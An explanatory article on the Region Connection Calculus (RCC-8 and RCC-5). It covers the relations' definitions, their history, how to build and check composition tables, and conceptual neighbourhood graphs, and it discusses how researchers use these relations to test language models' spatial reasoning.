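# Testing Qualitative Spatial Reasoning in AI Systems with the Region Connection Calculus (RCC-8 and RCC-5)

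## The relations of RCC-8 and RCC-5 and why they make a test

The Region Connection Calculus (RCC) is a formal language for describing whether two regions of space are apart, touch, overlap or coincide, or whether one lies inside the other. It uses no sizes, distances, directions or coordinates. RCC belongs to qualitative spatial reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that works with relations people express in words, such as "in", "touching" and "part of", instead of measurements. The best-known version, RCC-8, has eight relations, and a coarser version, RCC-5, has five.

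Computer scientists developed RCC around 1990 for uses such as geographic databases, robot navigation and computer vision. It is now also used to test language models. In *An Evaluation of ChatGPT-4's Qualitative Spatial Reasoning Capabilities in RCC-8*, Cohn (2023) asked a single chatbot questions about the eight relations. Cohn and Blackwell (2026) asked 32 models such questions in *QSTRBench*. The right answers follow from the definitions of the relations, which all start from one idea.

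### From connection to parthood

That idea is connection, written C(x,y) and read "x is connected to y". It is intended to mean that the closures of x and y (each region together with its boundary) share at least one point. Arizona and Colorado, for example, are connected even though they meet only at a corner.

Two axioms govern the relation C. Every region is connected to itself, C(x,x), and connection is symmetric, C(x,y) → C(y,x). These conditions are so weak that "lies within a day's walk of" satisfies both, though it has nothing to do with touching. The full theory adds axioms for a universal region and for complements, sums, products and differences of regions, but Gan (2023), in *On Some Meta-Theoretic Topological Features of the Region Connection Calculus*, argues that even the full list leaves the meaning of C open. The formulas therefore have to come with the interpretation of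 C as "closures share a point", and Cohn and Blackwell state it when they give a model the formulas.

In the standard reading, a region is a non-empty regular closed set, which is a set of points equal to the closure of its interior. It is a solid piece of space that includes its boundary and has no isolated points or parts without width, so a line is not a region. A country with offshore islands is a region, and so is a country with a hole in it.

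Parthood comes next. In the formulas below, ∀z means "for every region z", ∃z "there is a region z", ∧ "and", and ¬ "not".

- **Part:** P(x,y) ≡ ∀z [C(z,x) → C(z,y)]. Whatever is connected to x is also connected to y.
- **Proper part:** PP(x,y) ≡ P(x,y) ∧ ¬P(y,x). x is part of y, and y is not part of x.
- **Overlap:** O(x,y) ≡ ∃z [P(z,x) ∧ P(z,y)]. Some region is part of both.

The definition of part never mentions containment, but examples from a map show why it works. Anything that touches or overlaps the German state of Hesse also touches or overlaps Germany, so Hesse is part of Germany. The Alps are not part of Bavaria, because the Swiss village of Zermatt is connected to the Alps but not to Bavaria. In general, if x extends outside y anywhere, a small enough region placed in that outside area will be connected to x but not to y, so the condition fails.

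With part and overlap in hand, contact from outside and the two kinds of inside follow.

- **External connection:** EC(x,y) ≡ C(x,y) ∧ ¬O(x,y). The regions touch but share no part.
- **Tangential proper part:** TPP(x,y) ≡ PP(x,y) ∧ ∃z [EC(z,x) ∧ EC(z,y)]. x is a proper part of y, and some third region touches both from outside.
- **Non-tangential proper part:** NTPP(x,y) ≡ PP(x,y) ∧ ¬∃z [EC(z,x) ∧ EC(z,y)]. x is a proper part of y, and no third region touches both from outside.

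The third region takes the place of a boundary in ordinary geometry. Austria touches both Bavaria and Germany from outside, so Bavaria reaches the edge of Germany. Hesse does not reach the edge, because nothing outside Germany touches it. If y is the whole of space, nothing lies outside it, so every proper part of y counts as non-tangential.

### Eight relations, exactly one at a time

Two regions are disconnected, DC(x,y), when C(x,y) is false. They are equal, EQ(x,y), when each is part of the other. They partially overlap, PO(x,y), when they overlap and neither is part of the other. The last two relations, TPPi and NTPPi, are TPP and NTPP with the regions swapped.

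| Relation | Reading | Example (x, y) | Converse | In RCC-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC | disconnected | Bavaria, Hamburg | DC | DR |
| EC | externally connected | Bavaria, Hesse | EC | DR |
| PO | partially overlapping | Bavaria, the Alps | PO | PO |
| TPP | tangential proper part | Bavaria, Germany | TPPi | PP |
| NTPP | non-tangential proper part | Hesse, Germany | NTPPi | PP |
| TPPi | has as a tangential proper part | Germany, Bavaria | TPP | PPi |
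| NTPPi | has as a non-tangential proper part | Germany, Hesse | NTPP | PPi |
| EQ | equal | the city of Berlin, the federal state of Berlin | EQ | EQ |

Exactly one of the eight base relations of RCC-8 holds between any two regions, so the set is called jointly exhaustive and pairwise disjoint. To see why, take two regions x and y. If they are not connected, the relation is DC. If they are connected but do not overlap, it is EC. If they overlap, it is PO when neither is part of the other and EQ when each is part of the other. If only one is part of the other, it is a proper part, which is tangential if some third region touches both from outside and non-tangential otherwise. Either x or y can be the proper part, so this last case covers the remaining four relations.

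The series requires overlapping regions to be connected, since otherwise a pair could be both DC and PO. The two axioms prove that they are. Suppose z is part of both x and y. By the first axiom, z is connected to itself, so it is also connected to x, because z is part of x. By the second axiom, x is then connected to z. Anything connected to z is connected to y, because z is part of y, so x is connected to y.

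The converse of a relation is the relation that holds when the two regions change places. If Bavaria is a tangential proper part (TPP) of Germany, then Germany stands in the converse relation, TPPi, to Bavaria. Each of DC, EC, PO and EQ is its own converse, because the order of the regions doesn't matter.

People regularly misunderstand two points about the relations. The first is that a region can be surrounded by another without being part of it. Brandenburg completely surrounds Berlin, but Berlin does not belong to it, so Brandenburg is a region with a hole and the relation between the two is EC. The second is that a "proper" part cannot be equal to the whole. The prompt in Cohn's 2023 study explains TPP(x,y) as "x is part of y and touches y's boundary", and *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2024) keeps that wording. Read literally,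 it also fits two equal regions, and only the accompanying statement that the eight relations exclude one another rules that reading out. The 2026 prompts fix this by adding that x and y "are not coincident".

### From eight relations to five

RCC-5 ignores whether boundaries touch. DC and EC merge into DR, "discrete", which holds whenever two regions do not overlap. TPP and NTPP merge into PP, "proper part", and TPPi and NTPPi merge into its converse, PPi. PO and EQ are unchanged. In RCC-5, Hamburg and Hesse therefore have the same relation to Bavaria, DR, and Bavaria and Hesse have the same relation to Germany, PP.

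All five RCC-5 relations can be stated using only part and overlap, so RCC-5 is a calculus of parthood (mereology), whereas RCC-8 combines parthood with contact. An evaluator can therefore use the two together to separate mistakes about parts from mistakes about boundaries. Answering PO where the right answer is TPP is a mistake about parts, and it is still wrong when the RCC-8 relations are merged into RCC-5, while answering NTPP for TPP is no longer wrong after the merger because the mistake concerned only the boundary.

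### Origins and relatives

The idea of basing a theory of space on regions and contact, without points as basic objects, is older than computing. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead used a two-place connection relation in 1929, and Bowman Clarke formalized it in papers published in 1981 and 1985. In Clarke's system, regions are connected when they share a point, and a region with its boundary differs from the same region without it. In the lecture slides *Qualitative Spatial Reasoning*, Cohn objects to this distinction by asking where the dividing surface goes when a stick is broken in half. Another difficulty is that Clarke's theory allows a region to have a proper part with nothing left over.

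Randell, Cui and Cohn (1992), in *A Spatial Logic based on Regions and Connection*, reinterpreted connection as contact between the closures of regions. This removes the distinction between regions with and without their boundaries, and it means that a region with a proper part always has another part that does not overlap the first. Later papers cite this work and Cohn, Bennett and colleagues (1997), *Qualitative Spatial Representation and Reasoning with the Region Connection Calculus*, for the relations. Antony Galton named the calculus, according to Cohn and Renz (2008), in *Qualitative Spatial Representation and Reasoning*. By January 2026 the two founding papers had nearly 4,000 citations between them on Google Scholar, and the 1992 paper had won a test-of-time award from the conference that published it.

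Max Egenhofer and colleagues derived nearly the same eight relations in a different way. For each region, their 9-intersection model divides the plane into interior, boundary and exterior. Pairing the three sets of one region with the three of another gives a grid of nine cells, each recording whether the two sets share a point. Nine yes-or-no entries allow 2⁹ = 512 grids, but only eight can occur between the kind of regions the model allows. "Disjoint" and "meet", which correspond to DC and EC, differ only in the boundary-boundary cell. In "overlap", which corresponds to PO, all nine pairs of sets share points. The other five relations are "inside" (NTPP), "coveredBy" (TPP), "contains" (NTPPi), "covers" (TPPi) and "equal" (EQ).

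The match is imperfect because, as Cohn and Renz note, the 9-intersection model covers only two-dimensional regions that are in one piece and have no holes, which excludes Brandenburg, while RCC-8 allows much more general regions. They add that reasoning in RCC-8 is computationally much simpler as a result. GeoSPARQL, the Open Geospatial Consortium's standard for querying geographic data on the web, includes both RCC-8 relations and Egenhofer's relations as query terms.

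Other versions of RCC make finer distinctions. RCC-8 assigns the same relation, EC, to Berlin and Brandenburg as to Bavaria and Hesse, although Brandenburg surrounds Berlin while Bavaria and Hesse lie side by side. RCC-23 and RCC-22 separate such cases using the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around a region. They distinguish whether x lies inside, partly inside or outside the hull of y, and likewise for y and the hull of x. Each of the nine resulting combinations could in principle occur with the regions touching or apart, which would split DC and EC into eighteen relations. But two regions cannot be apart while each lies inside the other's hull, so seventeen remain. Adding the other six RCC-8 relations gives RCC-23. RCC-22 also drops the relation in which the regions touch and each lies inside the other's hull, which can arise only between regions that are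 in several pieces or are held together at a single point.

### Why evaluators use it

A test built on a calculus of this kind usually asks three sorts of question:

- **Converse:** if TPP(x,y), what is the relation between y and x?
- **Composition:** if TPP(x,y) and EC(y,z), which relations are possible between x and z?
- **Conceptual neighbours:** which relations can directly follow EC as the regions move or change shape continuously?

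These questions, asked about every relation and every ordered pair of relations, total 8 + 64 + 8 = 80 for RCC-8 and 5 + 25 + 5 = 35 for RCC-5, so an evaluator can ask all of them instead of a sample. By contrast, one calculus of oriented points has 72 base relations and therefore 5,184 compositions, and Cohn and Blackwell left it out of their 2026 benchmark because it was too large and too expensive to run. Even without it, one pass of the benchmark's 1,806 questions, which cover nine calculi, cost about $560 with OpenAI's o1 model.

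The answer key follows from the definitions of the relations, and existing programs can supply it, whereas most tests of everyday spatial sense rely on somebody's judgement of what a scene or a sentence implies. The size of the test would matter little if the key were doubtful. Cohn and Blackwell took the RCC-8 and RCC-5 compositions and converses from GQR, a solver for qualitative calculi, and describe their benchmark as "correct by construction". That description fits the composition and converse questions best, since they copied the lists of neighbours for both calculi from published work.

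An exact answer key also requires agreement about what a region is. *Interpreting Topological Logics Over Euclidean Spaces* (2010) points out that which statements are valid depends on exactly which regions are allowed. Cohn's 2023 composition prompt did not state the kind of region, a companion prompt specified one-piece regions in two dimensions, and the 2026 prompts specify regular closed regions of uniform dimension. The choice seems to matter little for single compositions, because RCC-8 and the more restrictive 9-intersection model have the same composition table. It could matter for larger problems, where the two models differ in difficulty.

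GQR and a similar program, SparQ, also set the standard of comparison. Cohn and Blackwell observe that either would score 100% on the benchmark if the questions were translated into its notation. A language model that is usually right is therefore a poor substitute, but it needs no translation, which is much of its practical interest. The 2024 study examined whether a model could replace a symbolic reasoner and accept questions in plain English, and whether it could work out the tables for new calculi, which researchers mostly do by hand.

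The argument that these tests matter beyond the calculus is that people mostly describe space with prepositions, an observation that opens all three studies. But prepositions match the RCC relations only loosely. Cohn and Renz remark that "in" alone has many meanings. The wine in a glass is not part of the glass, and RCC-8 classes the two as externally connected. The questions test whether a model can work with the relations as defined, which is narrower than understanding "in".

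Cohn wrote in 2023 that he chose RCC-8 over other calculi for its "ubiquity" in the research literature. A well-known calculus has well-checked tables, but those tables are probably also in the models' training data.

RCC-8 is a standard test only in the sense that researchers use it as one. Cohn, who helped invent the calculus, and Blackwell produced the main series of studies, and a few other groups have since tested models on RCC-8 or similar relations. No standards body has adopted it as a test of AI systems. GeoSPARQL standardises the relations as terms for querying data, but it does not define a measure of how well a machine reasons with them.

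## How to build and check the composition table

Of the 80 questions in a full RCC-8 test, 64 ask for a composition. The composition of two base relations R and S, written R ∘ S, is the set of base relations that are possible between x and z when R holds between x and y and S holds between y and z. For example, Bavaria and Schleswig-Holstein are both tangential proper parts (TPP) of Germany, and Germany touches Austria from outside (EC). Bavaria also touches Austria from outside (EC), but Schleswig-Holstein is disconnected from it (DC). So TPP(x,y) and EC(y,z) allow either EC or DC between x and z. No other relation is possible, so TPP ∘ EC = {DC, EC}.

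In general:

R ∘ S = {T : there are regions x, y and z with R(x,y), S(y,z) and T(x,z)}

To fill one cell of the composition table, an evaluator checks each of the eight candidates for T. A candidate belongs in the cell if some three regions satisfy both the cell's two given relations and the candidate. One example is therefore enough to include a candidate, but excluding it requires a proof that no such regions exist. The whole table has 64 cells, so it requires 512 decisions.

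### The two tables

The RCC-8 table below has the same entries as the one that Cohn reprinted in 2023 from the 1997 paper on the calculus. The row gives the relation of x to y, the column gives the relation of y to z, and "all" means all eight relations. Four sets fill 24 of the cells between them, so they have short names, with an i marking the converse as it does in TPPi:

- A = {DC, EC, PO, TPP, NTPP}
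- Ai = {DC, EC, PO, TPPi, NTPPi}
- B = {PO, TPP, NTPP}
- Bi = {PO, TPPi, NTPPi}

| | DC | EC | PO | TPP | NTPP | TPPi | NTPPi | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DC** | all | A | A | A | A | DC | DC | DC |
| **EC** | Ai | DC, EC, PO, TPP, TPPi, EQ | A | EC, PO, TPP, NTPP | B | DC, EC | DC | EC |
| **PO** | Ai | Ai | all | B | B | Ai | Ai | PO |
| **TPP** | DC | DC, EC | A | TPP, NTPP | NTPP | DC, EC, PO, TPP, TPPi, EQ | Ai | TPP |
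| **NTPP** | DC | DC | A | NTPP | NTPP | A | all | NTPP |
| **TPPi** | Ai | EC, PO, TPPi, NTPPi | Bi | PO, TPP, TPPi, EQ | B | TPPi, NTPPi | NTPPi | TPPi |
| **NTPPi** | Ai | Bi | Bi | Bi | all except DC and EC | NTPPi | NTPPi | NTPPi |
| **EQ** | DC | EC | PO | TPP | NTPP | TPPi | NTPPi | EQ |

The RCC-5 table comes from Bennett (1997), in *Logical Representations for Automated Reasoning about Spatial Relationships*. Here "all" means all five.

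| | DR | PO | PP | PPi | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DR** | all | DR, PO, PP | DR, PO, PP | DR | DR |
| **PO** | DR, PO, PPi | all | PO, PP | DR, PO, PPi | PO |
| **PP** | DR | DR, PO, PP | PP | all | PP |
| **PPi** | DR, PO, PPi | PO, PPi | PO, PP, PPi, EQ | PPi | PPi |
| **EQ** | DR | PO | PP | PPi | EQ |

Relation names vary between publications. *A Survey of Qualitative Spatial and Temporal Calculi* (Dylla, Lee and colleagues, 2016) uses DC for the RCC-5 relation that most others call DR. Unlike DC in RCC-8, this relation also covers regions that touch. An evaluator who takes the two keys from different sources has to watch for this difference.

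### Three cells by hand

The first composition to work out is TPP ∘ NTPP, where x is a tangential proper part of y and y is a non-tangential proper part of z. Anything connected to x is connected to y, and so to z, which makes x part of z. If z were also part of x, it would be part of y, which is impossible because y is a proper part of z. So x is a proper part of z, and the remaining step is to determine whether it is tangential (TPP) or non-tangential (NTPP).

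Suppose x reaches the edge of z. Then some region w touches both x and z from outside. Since w is connected to x, it is also connected to y. It doesn't overlap y, because anything it shared with y it would also share with z. So w touches both y and z from outside, which the definition of NTPP(y,z) forbids. NTPP is therefore the only possible relation between x and z. It does occur, for example in three nested discs where the smallest touches the inside edge of the middle one. The argument doesn't depend on x reaching the edge of y, so the same result holds for NTPP ∘ NTPP.

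Examples are enough to fill in the cell for DC ∘ DC. Whichever of the eight relations holds between x and z, y can be placed far from both, so all eight are possible. Cohn opened the 2023 test with this cell, and ChatGPT-4 answered that only DC and EC were possible. It said that the other relations would imply some connection between x and z "through y", but y touches neither of them.

TPP ∘ TPPi gives the possible relations between x and z when TPP(x,y) and TPPi(y,z) hold. TPPi(y,z) is the same as TPP(z,y), so x and z are both proper parts of y that touch y's boundary. Examples in which y is a square show that six relations are possible. Small squares in opposite corners of y are DC. The left and right halves are EC, and the left two thirds and right two thirds are PO. If x is a small square and z is a larger one in the same corner, the relation is TPP, and swapping them gives TPPi. If x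 and z are the same region, the relation is EQ.

NTPP is impossible here. Because x reaches the edge of y, some region w touches both x and y from outside. If x is part of z, then w is also connected to z. But w can't overlap z, because z is part of y and w doesn't overlap y. So w touches both x and z from outside, which means x reaches the edge of z, and NTPP doesn't allow that. The same argument with x and z exchanged excludes NTPPi, and the cell has six entries.

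### From an RCC-8 cell to an RCC-5 cell

Bennett obtained the whole RCC-5 table by merging cells of the RCC-8 one. For PPi ∘ PP, the relation PPi covers TPPi and NTPPi, and PP covers TPP and NTPP, so there are four cells to combine:

- TPPi ∘ TPP = {PO, TPP, TPPi, EQ}
- TPPi ∘ NTPP = {PO, TPP, NTPP}
- NTPPi ∘ TPP = {PO, TPPi, NTPPi}
- NTPPi ∘ NTPP = {PO, TPP, NTPP, TPPi, NTPPi, EQ}

Together they contain every relation except DC and EC. In RCC-5 terms, these relations are {PO, PP, PPi, EQ}. DR is missing because y lies inside both x and z, so x and z must overlap. Merging works only from RCC-8 to RCC-5, because an RCC-5 cell lacks the boundary information needed to recover the four RCC-8 cells.

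### What the table contains

Fifteen of the 64 RCC-8 cells involve EQ and are trivial. The other 49, which Cohn asked about in 2023, break down by size as follows.

| Relations in the cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 12 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

These 49 cells hold 178 relations out of a possible 49 × 8 = 392. Adding one for each of the 15 EQ cells gives 193, the same total that *Relation Variables in Qualitative Spatial Reasoning* reports. Only DC ∘ DC, PO ∘ PO and NTPP ∘ NTPPi allow all eight relations.

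Some relations are possible in many more cells than others. In the 49 RCC-8 cells where neither input is EQ, PO is possible in 33, DC in 29, EC in 25, each of the four proper-part relations in 21, and EQ in only seven. The 16 corresponding cells in RCC-5 contain 45 relations in total. Four of these cells allow only one relation, and three allow all five.

Such totals also help check published results. In Cohn's tally, ChatGPT-4 correctly gave 85 relations and wrongly omitted 49. Every relation in the key is either given or omitted, so these figures should add up to 178, but they add up to 134. The tally is therefore inconsistent with the table printed in the same paper, and the overall score calculated from it, 71.94%, is best treated as approximate.

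### Checks that catch mistakes

The easiest check uses EQ. If x and y are the same region, they have the same relation to z, so the EQ row must repeat the column headings. Likewise, the EQ column must repeat the row headings. EQ can appear as an answer only where S is the converse of R, because if x and z are the same region, the relation of y to z is the relation of y to x. This accounts for the seven cells counted above.

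A more searching check uses converses. Going from z to x instead of from x to z reverses the order of the two steps and turns each relation into its converse:

converse of (R ∘ S) = (converse of S) ∘ (converse of R)

TPP ∘ EC is {DC, EC}. The converse of TPP is TPPi, and DC and EC are their own converses, so EC ∘ TPPi should also be {DC, EC}, as it is in the table. A pair of entries whose results differ is better for catching mistakes. For example, EC ∘ TPP is {EC, PO, TPP, NTPP}, so TPPi ∘ EC must be {EC, PO, TPPi, NTPPi}, which also matches the table.

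This rule links 42 of the 49 cells in 21 pairs. Each of the remaining seven, such as TPP ∘ TPPi, is its own partner, so its set must contain the converse of every relation in it. If one of these seven contains TPP but not TPPi, it fails the check.

The converse check won't find a mistake if the same mistake is in both cells of a pair. A fuller check treats every entry as a triangle of three regions that can be read from any corner in either direction. For example, Schleswig-Holstein (x), Germany (y) and Austria (z) form a triangle with TPP(x,y), EC(y,z) and DC(x,z). This one configuration requires an entry in six different cells.

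| Route through the regions | Cell | Required entry |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | TPP ∘ EC | DC |
| z, y, x | EC ∘ TPPi | DC |
| y, x, z | TPPi ∘ DC | EC |
| z, x, y | DC ∘ TPP | EC |
| x, z, y | DC ∘ EC | TPP |
| y, z, x | EC ∘ DC | TPPi |

Bennett counted 104 different triangles for RCC-8, ignoring the starting corner and the direction. That is about a fifth of the 512 combinations, so most of the work in a cell-by-cell calculation is repetition.

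None of these checks would detect a triangle missing from all its cells. Detecting that requires actual regions. In *On A Semi-Automatic Method for Generating Composition Tables*, Liu and Li (2011) proposed drawing three objects at random, working out the relations between them, recording the resulting entries, and repeating until no new entries appear. Every entry found this way is correct, because three actual objects satisfy it. An entry that never appears may be impossible, or the pool of objects may be too small. For Allen's interval algebra, which has 13 relations between stretches of time, the program found all 409 entries when the endpoints could take six whole-number values, but missed some with fewer. A very large pool is also a problem, because random endpoints then rarely coincide.

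For RCC-8, discs are convenient objects. If x has radius r, z has radius s and their centres are a distance d apart, the relation follows from arithmetic:

- DC if d > r + s, and EC if d = r + s
- PO if d lies strictly between |r − s| and r + s
- TPP if r < s and d = s − r, and NTPP if r < s and d < s − r
- EQ if r = s and d = 0

The conditions for TPPi and NTPPi are those for TPP and NTPP with r and s exchanged. If the centres and radii are whole numbers, exact contact is common enough for a search to find. For example, discs of radius 1, 2 and 3 can be centred at the corners of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 so that they all touch one another, which confirms that EC belongs to EC ∘ EC. Comparing squared distances avoids rounding errors that would turn EC into DC or PO.

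### How researchers first computed the tables

James Allen published the composition table for time intervals in 1983 and called it a transitivity table. For decades afterwards, Liu and Li write, researchers usually made such tables by hand, going through the triples one at a time, and they made mistakes. For the cardinal direction calculus, which has 218 relations, other researchers found errors in the first published method, and their replacement also gave wrong answers in several cases.

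Randell, Cohn and Cui set the problem as a challenge in a 1992 conference paper, *Computing Transitivity Tables*. It was difficult because the definitions use first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some". Parthood is defined by a statement about every region z, and TPP by a statement that some region z exists. A program can search for a proof that a combination of three relations is impossible, but if the combination is possible, no such proof exists and the search may never end. Even the successful searches took a long time.

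Bennett avoided this by translating the relations into propositional logic, which has no "every" or "some", only letters joined by words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". The letters stand for regions (without their boundaries), and a formula is true when it describes the whole of space. Ordinary propositional logic is enough for RCC-5, but it can't distinguish regions that touch from regions that are apart. For RCC-8, Bennett therefore used intuitionistic logic, a weaker system in which "x or not x" is not always true. Here, "not x" is everything outside x except x's boundary, so "not x or not y" covers all of space if x and y are apart, but leaves out the points of contact if they touch.

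Each relation then becomes a set of formulas that must be true and another set that must not follow from them. NTPP(x,y) requires "not x or y". TPP(x,y) requires "if x then y" and forbids "not x or y". We can use these formulas to check whether TPP can belong to TPP ∘ NTPP. The premises TPP(x,y) and NTPP(y,z) give "if x then y" and "not y or z". Wherever "not y" is true, "not x" is also true, so "not x or z" follows. But TPP(x,z) forbids that formula, so TPP is impossible. The longer derivation by hand used the region w to reach the same result.

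Deciding whether one propositional formula follows from others is a finite task, even in intuitionistic logic. Bennett's program produced the full RCC-8 table in under 244 seconds on a Sparc1 workstation, and the RCC-23 table, the 1992 challenge, in three and a half hours on a Sparc10. According to Bennett, the program came early in the doctoral research, and much of the remaining research went into finding out exactly how it worked. The program also revealed a mistake in a similar RCC-23 table that Cohn, Randell, Cui and Bennett had published in 1993. They had constructed that table by building models of the configurations, and it excluded some that are possible in three dimensions.

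Today an evaluator can copy the tables from the solvers GQR and SparQ. *GQR*, by Westphal, Wölfl and Gantner, describes a solver for any calculus of two-place relations. The program reads the description of a calculus from a file, and it supports RCC-5 and RCC-8, among others. SparQ is free software, and the University of Bamberg's *SparQ* page lists reference implementations of spatial calculi among the project's aims. Cohn and Blackwell preferred calculi available in these two programs to avoid transcription errors. They took their RCC-5 and RCC-8 answer keys from GQR and the compositions for the 9-intersection model from SparQ, and they made the RCC-22 key by removing one relation from GQR's RCC-23.

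GQR, however, reads the table from a description file instead of deriving it from the definitions of the relations. Copying the table avoids typing errors, but any error in the file would also appear in the key. This risk is small for RCC-8 because many people have used the table and Egenhofer's model leads to the same one. The checks above are still worth running, particularly after renaming relations or merging cells, and take only a few lines of code.

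### What an entry means

An entry T in the cell R ∘ S means that some x, y and z satisfy x R y, y S z and x T z. It does not mean that such a y exists for every x and z in relation T. Dylla and colleagues illustrate the difference with whole numbers. If x < y and y < z, then x < z, so "less than" composed with itself gives "less than". Yet 0 is less than 1, and no whole number lies between them.

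The same thing happens with regions. DC ∘ DC contains EC, because two touching regions can both be disconnected from a third. Let z be the complement of x, meaning everything outside x together with the shared boundary. The two regions touch but do not overlap, so EC(x,z) holds. But together they fill all of space, so no region y is disconnected from both.

Composition in the sense used here is called weak. Strong composition makes the further demand, for every T in the cell:

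T(x,z) → ∃y [R(x,y) ∧ S(y,z)]

Bennett noticed that the RCC-8 table does not meet this requirement, and all the failures he knew of involved the universal region, which fills all of space. For example, EC ∘ TPP contains NTPP. If z is the universal region, every other region, including x, is a non-tangential proper part of z, so no y can be a tangential proper part of it. Bennett suggested that removing the universal region from the theory might solve the problem.

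The strong reading doesn't hold, as the complement example shows, since neither x nor its complement is the universal region. Li and Ying checked each cell of the table in *Region Connection Calculus* (2003) and proved that no model of the full theory satisfies the strong reading. They also proved that every model satisfies the weak reading, which is the result an answer key needs.

Another idea was to split the relations more finely until strong composition held. Li, Li and Ying (2003), in *Relational reasoning in the Region Connection Calculus*, showed that this fails in general, because in some models the splitting never ends. Strong composition does hold for the RCC-8 table if the regions are restricted to closed discs in the plane, or to one-piece regions bounded by a simple closed curve, but then a disc's complement no longer counts as a region. Li and colleagues allowed complements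 by taking discs and their complements as the regions and using 11 relations that treat complements as a separate case.

The wording of a test question determines whether the composition table can be used to answer it. The table gives the weak composition, which is the answer to "Which relations are possible between x and z?" It can't be relied on for whether a suitable y must exist for a given x and z, because that question has different answers.

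The answer key also has to be exact. Dylla and colleagues point out that a solver can safely use a table with extra entries, because they only weaken its conclusions, but a missing entry makes it reject possible situations. In an answer key, either error causes a correct answer to be marked wrong.

### What the table assumes about regions

The table is the same whether regions in the plane may have holes and several parts or must be in one piece. This is because every entry has an example made of discs, according to a result by Ivo Düntsch that Li and colleagues cite, and the exclusions hold for all regular closed regions.

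The table does depend on other assumptions, one of which is that regions are not empty. In TPPi ∘ TPP, y is part of both x and z, so x and z must overlap. If y could be empty, it would be part of every region, and x and z could be disconnected. Space must also be large enough and connected. The axioms that Li and colleagues use require every region other than the whole of space to be disconnected from some region and to touch its own complement. Without the second requirement, space could consist of two separate pieces, each the complement of the other but disconnected from it.

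Dimension also matters if regions must be in one piece. On a line, such regions are intervals, and an interval y has only two ends. If x and z both touch y from outside, they are apart when they touch opposite ends. When they touch the same end, they are equal or one contains the other. EC ∘ EC therefore shrinks from six relations to four: DC, TPP, TPPi and EQ. In the plane, x and z can both touch y while also touching or partly overlapping each other, which adds EC and PO. A model that took "region" to mean a stretch of road would give the four-relation answer, which is correct for roads but doesn't match the answer key, so the question must specify the kind of region.

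## How to decide which relations are neighbours

Two relations are conceptual neighbours if one can turn into the other, with no third relation in between, as the regions move or change shape continuously. DC and EC are neighbours because two separate regions can come into contact. DC and PO are not, because the regions have to touch before they can overlap.

Randell and Cohn introduced the idea of neighbouring relations in 1989 under the name "continuity network", according to Cohn. The term "conceptual neighbourhood" comes from Christian Freksa's 1992 work on time intervals.

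The answer key for neighbour questions is less settled than the composition table. The table follows from the definitions of the relations and the kind of region allowed, but the neighbours also depend on which changes count as continuous.

### The two graphs

The standard graph for RCC-8 has 11 edges, each joining a pair of neighbours. *Tractable Fragments of Temporal Sequences of Topological Information* (Cohen-Solal, 2020) lists the same neighbours for each relation. Merging the relations as in RCC-5 leaves six edges, because three of the 11 join relations that are merged with each other, and two pairs of edges each become a single edge.

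| RCC-8 edge | RCC-5 edge |
|---|---|
| DC–EC | none (both are DR) |
| EC–PO | DR–PO |
| PO–TPP | PO–PP |
| PO–TPPi | PO–PPi |
| TPP–NTPP | none (both are PP) |
| TPPi–NTPPi | none (both are PPi) |
| PO–EQ | PO–EQ |
| TPP–EQ | PP–EQ |
| NTPP–EQ | PP–EQ |
| TPPi–EQ | PPi–EQ |
| NTPPi–EQ | PPi–EQ |

The first six edges in the table come from sliding one disc across another. Let x have radius 1 and y radius 3, and let x move in a straight line through the centre of y. The relation is DC while the centres are more than 4 apart, EC at exactly 4, PO between 4 and 2, TPP at exactly 2, and NTPP below 2. As x moves out again, the relations occur in reverse order. If x is the larger disc, TPPi and NTPPi replace TPP and NTPP. The other five edges all involve EQ.

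An edge means that at least one pair of regions can make the change, though other pairs may not be able to. EC and DC are neighbours, for example, but Berlin fills a hole in Brandenburg, so it can't go from EC to DC by sliding without overlapping Brandenburg, and would have to shrink instead. Davis (2012), in a chapter of *Qualitative Spatio-Temporal Representation and Reasoning*, gives the similar example of two interlocked jigsaw pieces, which can be separated only by lifting one out of the plane.

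### The edges at EQ

Suppose two discs of the same size, x and y, lie exactly on top of each other. If one slides, however slightly, the relation changes from EQ to PO. If x shrinks about its centre, its whole boundary moves inside y at once and the relation becomes NTPP. If x grows about its centre, the relation becomes NTPPi. The relation becomes TPP only if x shrinks towards a point on its edge, so that it still touches y's boundary there. If x grows away from that point, the relation becomes TPPi.

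So no single kind of change produces all five neighbours of EQ. Freksa had found the same with time intervals. Dube and Hall (2025) recount in *Conceptual Neighborhood Graphs* that he considered moving an interval, stretching it evenly about its centre, and stretching it from one end. Each kind of change gave a different graph.

If objects are rigid, most of the edges at EQ disappear. Galton, in *Towards an integrated logic of space, time, and motion*, found six cases for the relations a rigid body can have to a fixed region. If the two have the same size and shape, the sequence is DC–EC–PO–EQ. If the body fits inside the region with room to spare, the sequence is DC–EC–PO–TPP–NTPP. If it only just fits, as half a ball does in a ball of the same radius, the sequence stops at TPP. In two more cases the region fits inside the body, and TPPi and NTPPi replace TPP and NTPP. In the last case neither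 fits inside the other, as with a three-foot pole and a one-foot cube, and the sequence ends at PO. Together the six sequences contain seven edges, and the only one at EQ is PO–EQ.

Regions that can bend but not change size give the same seven edges. A proper part is smaller than the whole, so two regions of fixed size can't be equal at one time and part and whole at another. In *Temporal Sequences of Qualitative Information*, Cohen-Solal, Bouzid and Niveau (2017) give separate graphs for regions that can change size and regions that can't. They also point out that following the second graph's edges doesn't guarantee that a longer sequence is possible. The sequence TPP, PO, TPPi follows those edges, but x would have to be smaller than y at the start and larger at the end.

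### What makes a change continuous

Randell, Cui and Cohn presented the RCC-8 graph in 1992 without deriving it from a theory of motion. Galton and Ernest Davis later derived such graphs from a measure of how different two regions are. Under this approach, a region changes continuously if the difference between its shapes at two moments shrinks to zero as the moments get closer together. Which relations are neighbours therefore depends on the measure. *Continuous Shape Transformation and Metrics on Regions* (Davis, 2008) compares four such measures.

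The argument that DC can't jump to PO shows what a measure has to guarantee. First, suppose the regions are apart at some moment. The gap between them can't close instantly, so they stay apart for a while. Second, suppose they are apart up to some moment and overlap at that moment. They then share a small disc. Just before, each region must already have covered nearly all of that disc, so they already overlapped, which contradicts the assumption. The regions must therefore touch without overlapping in between.

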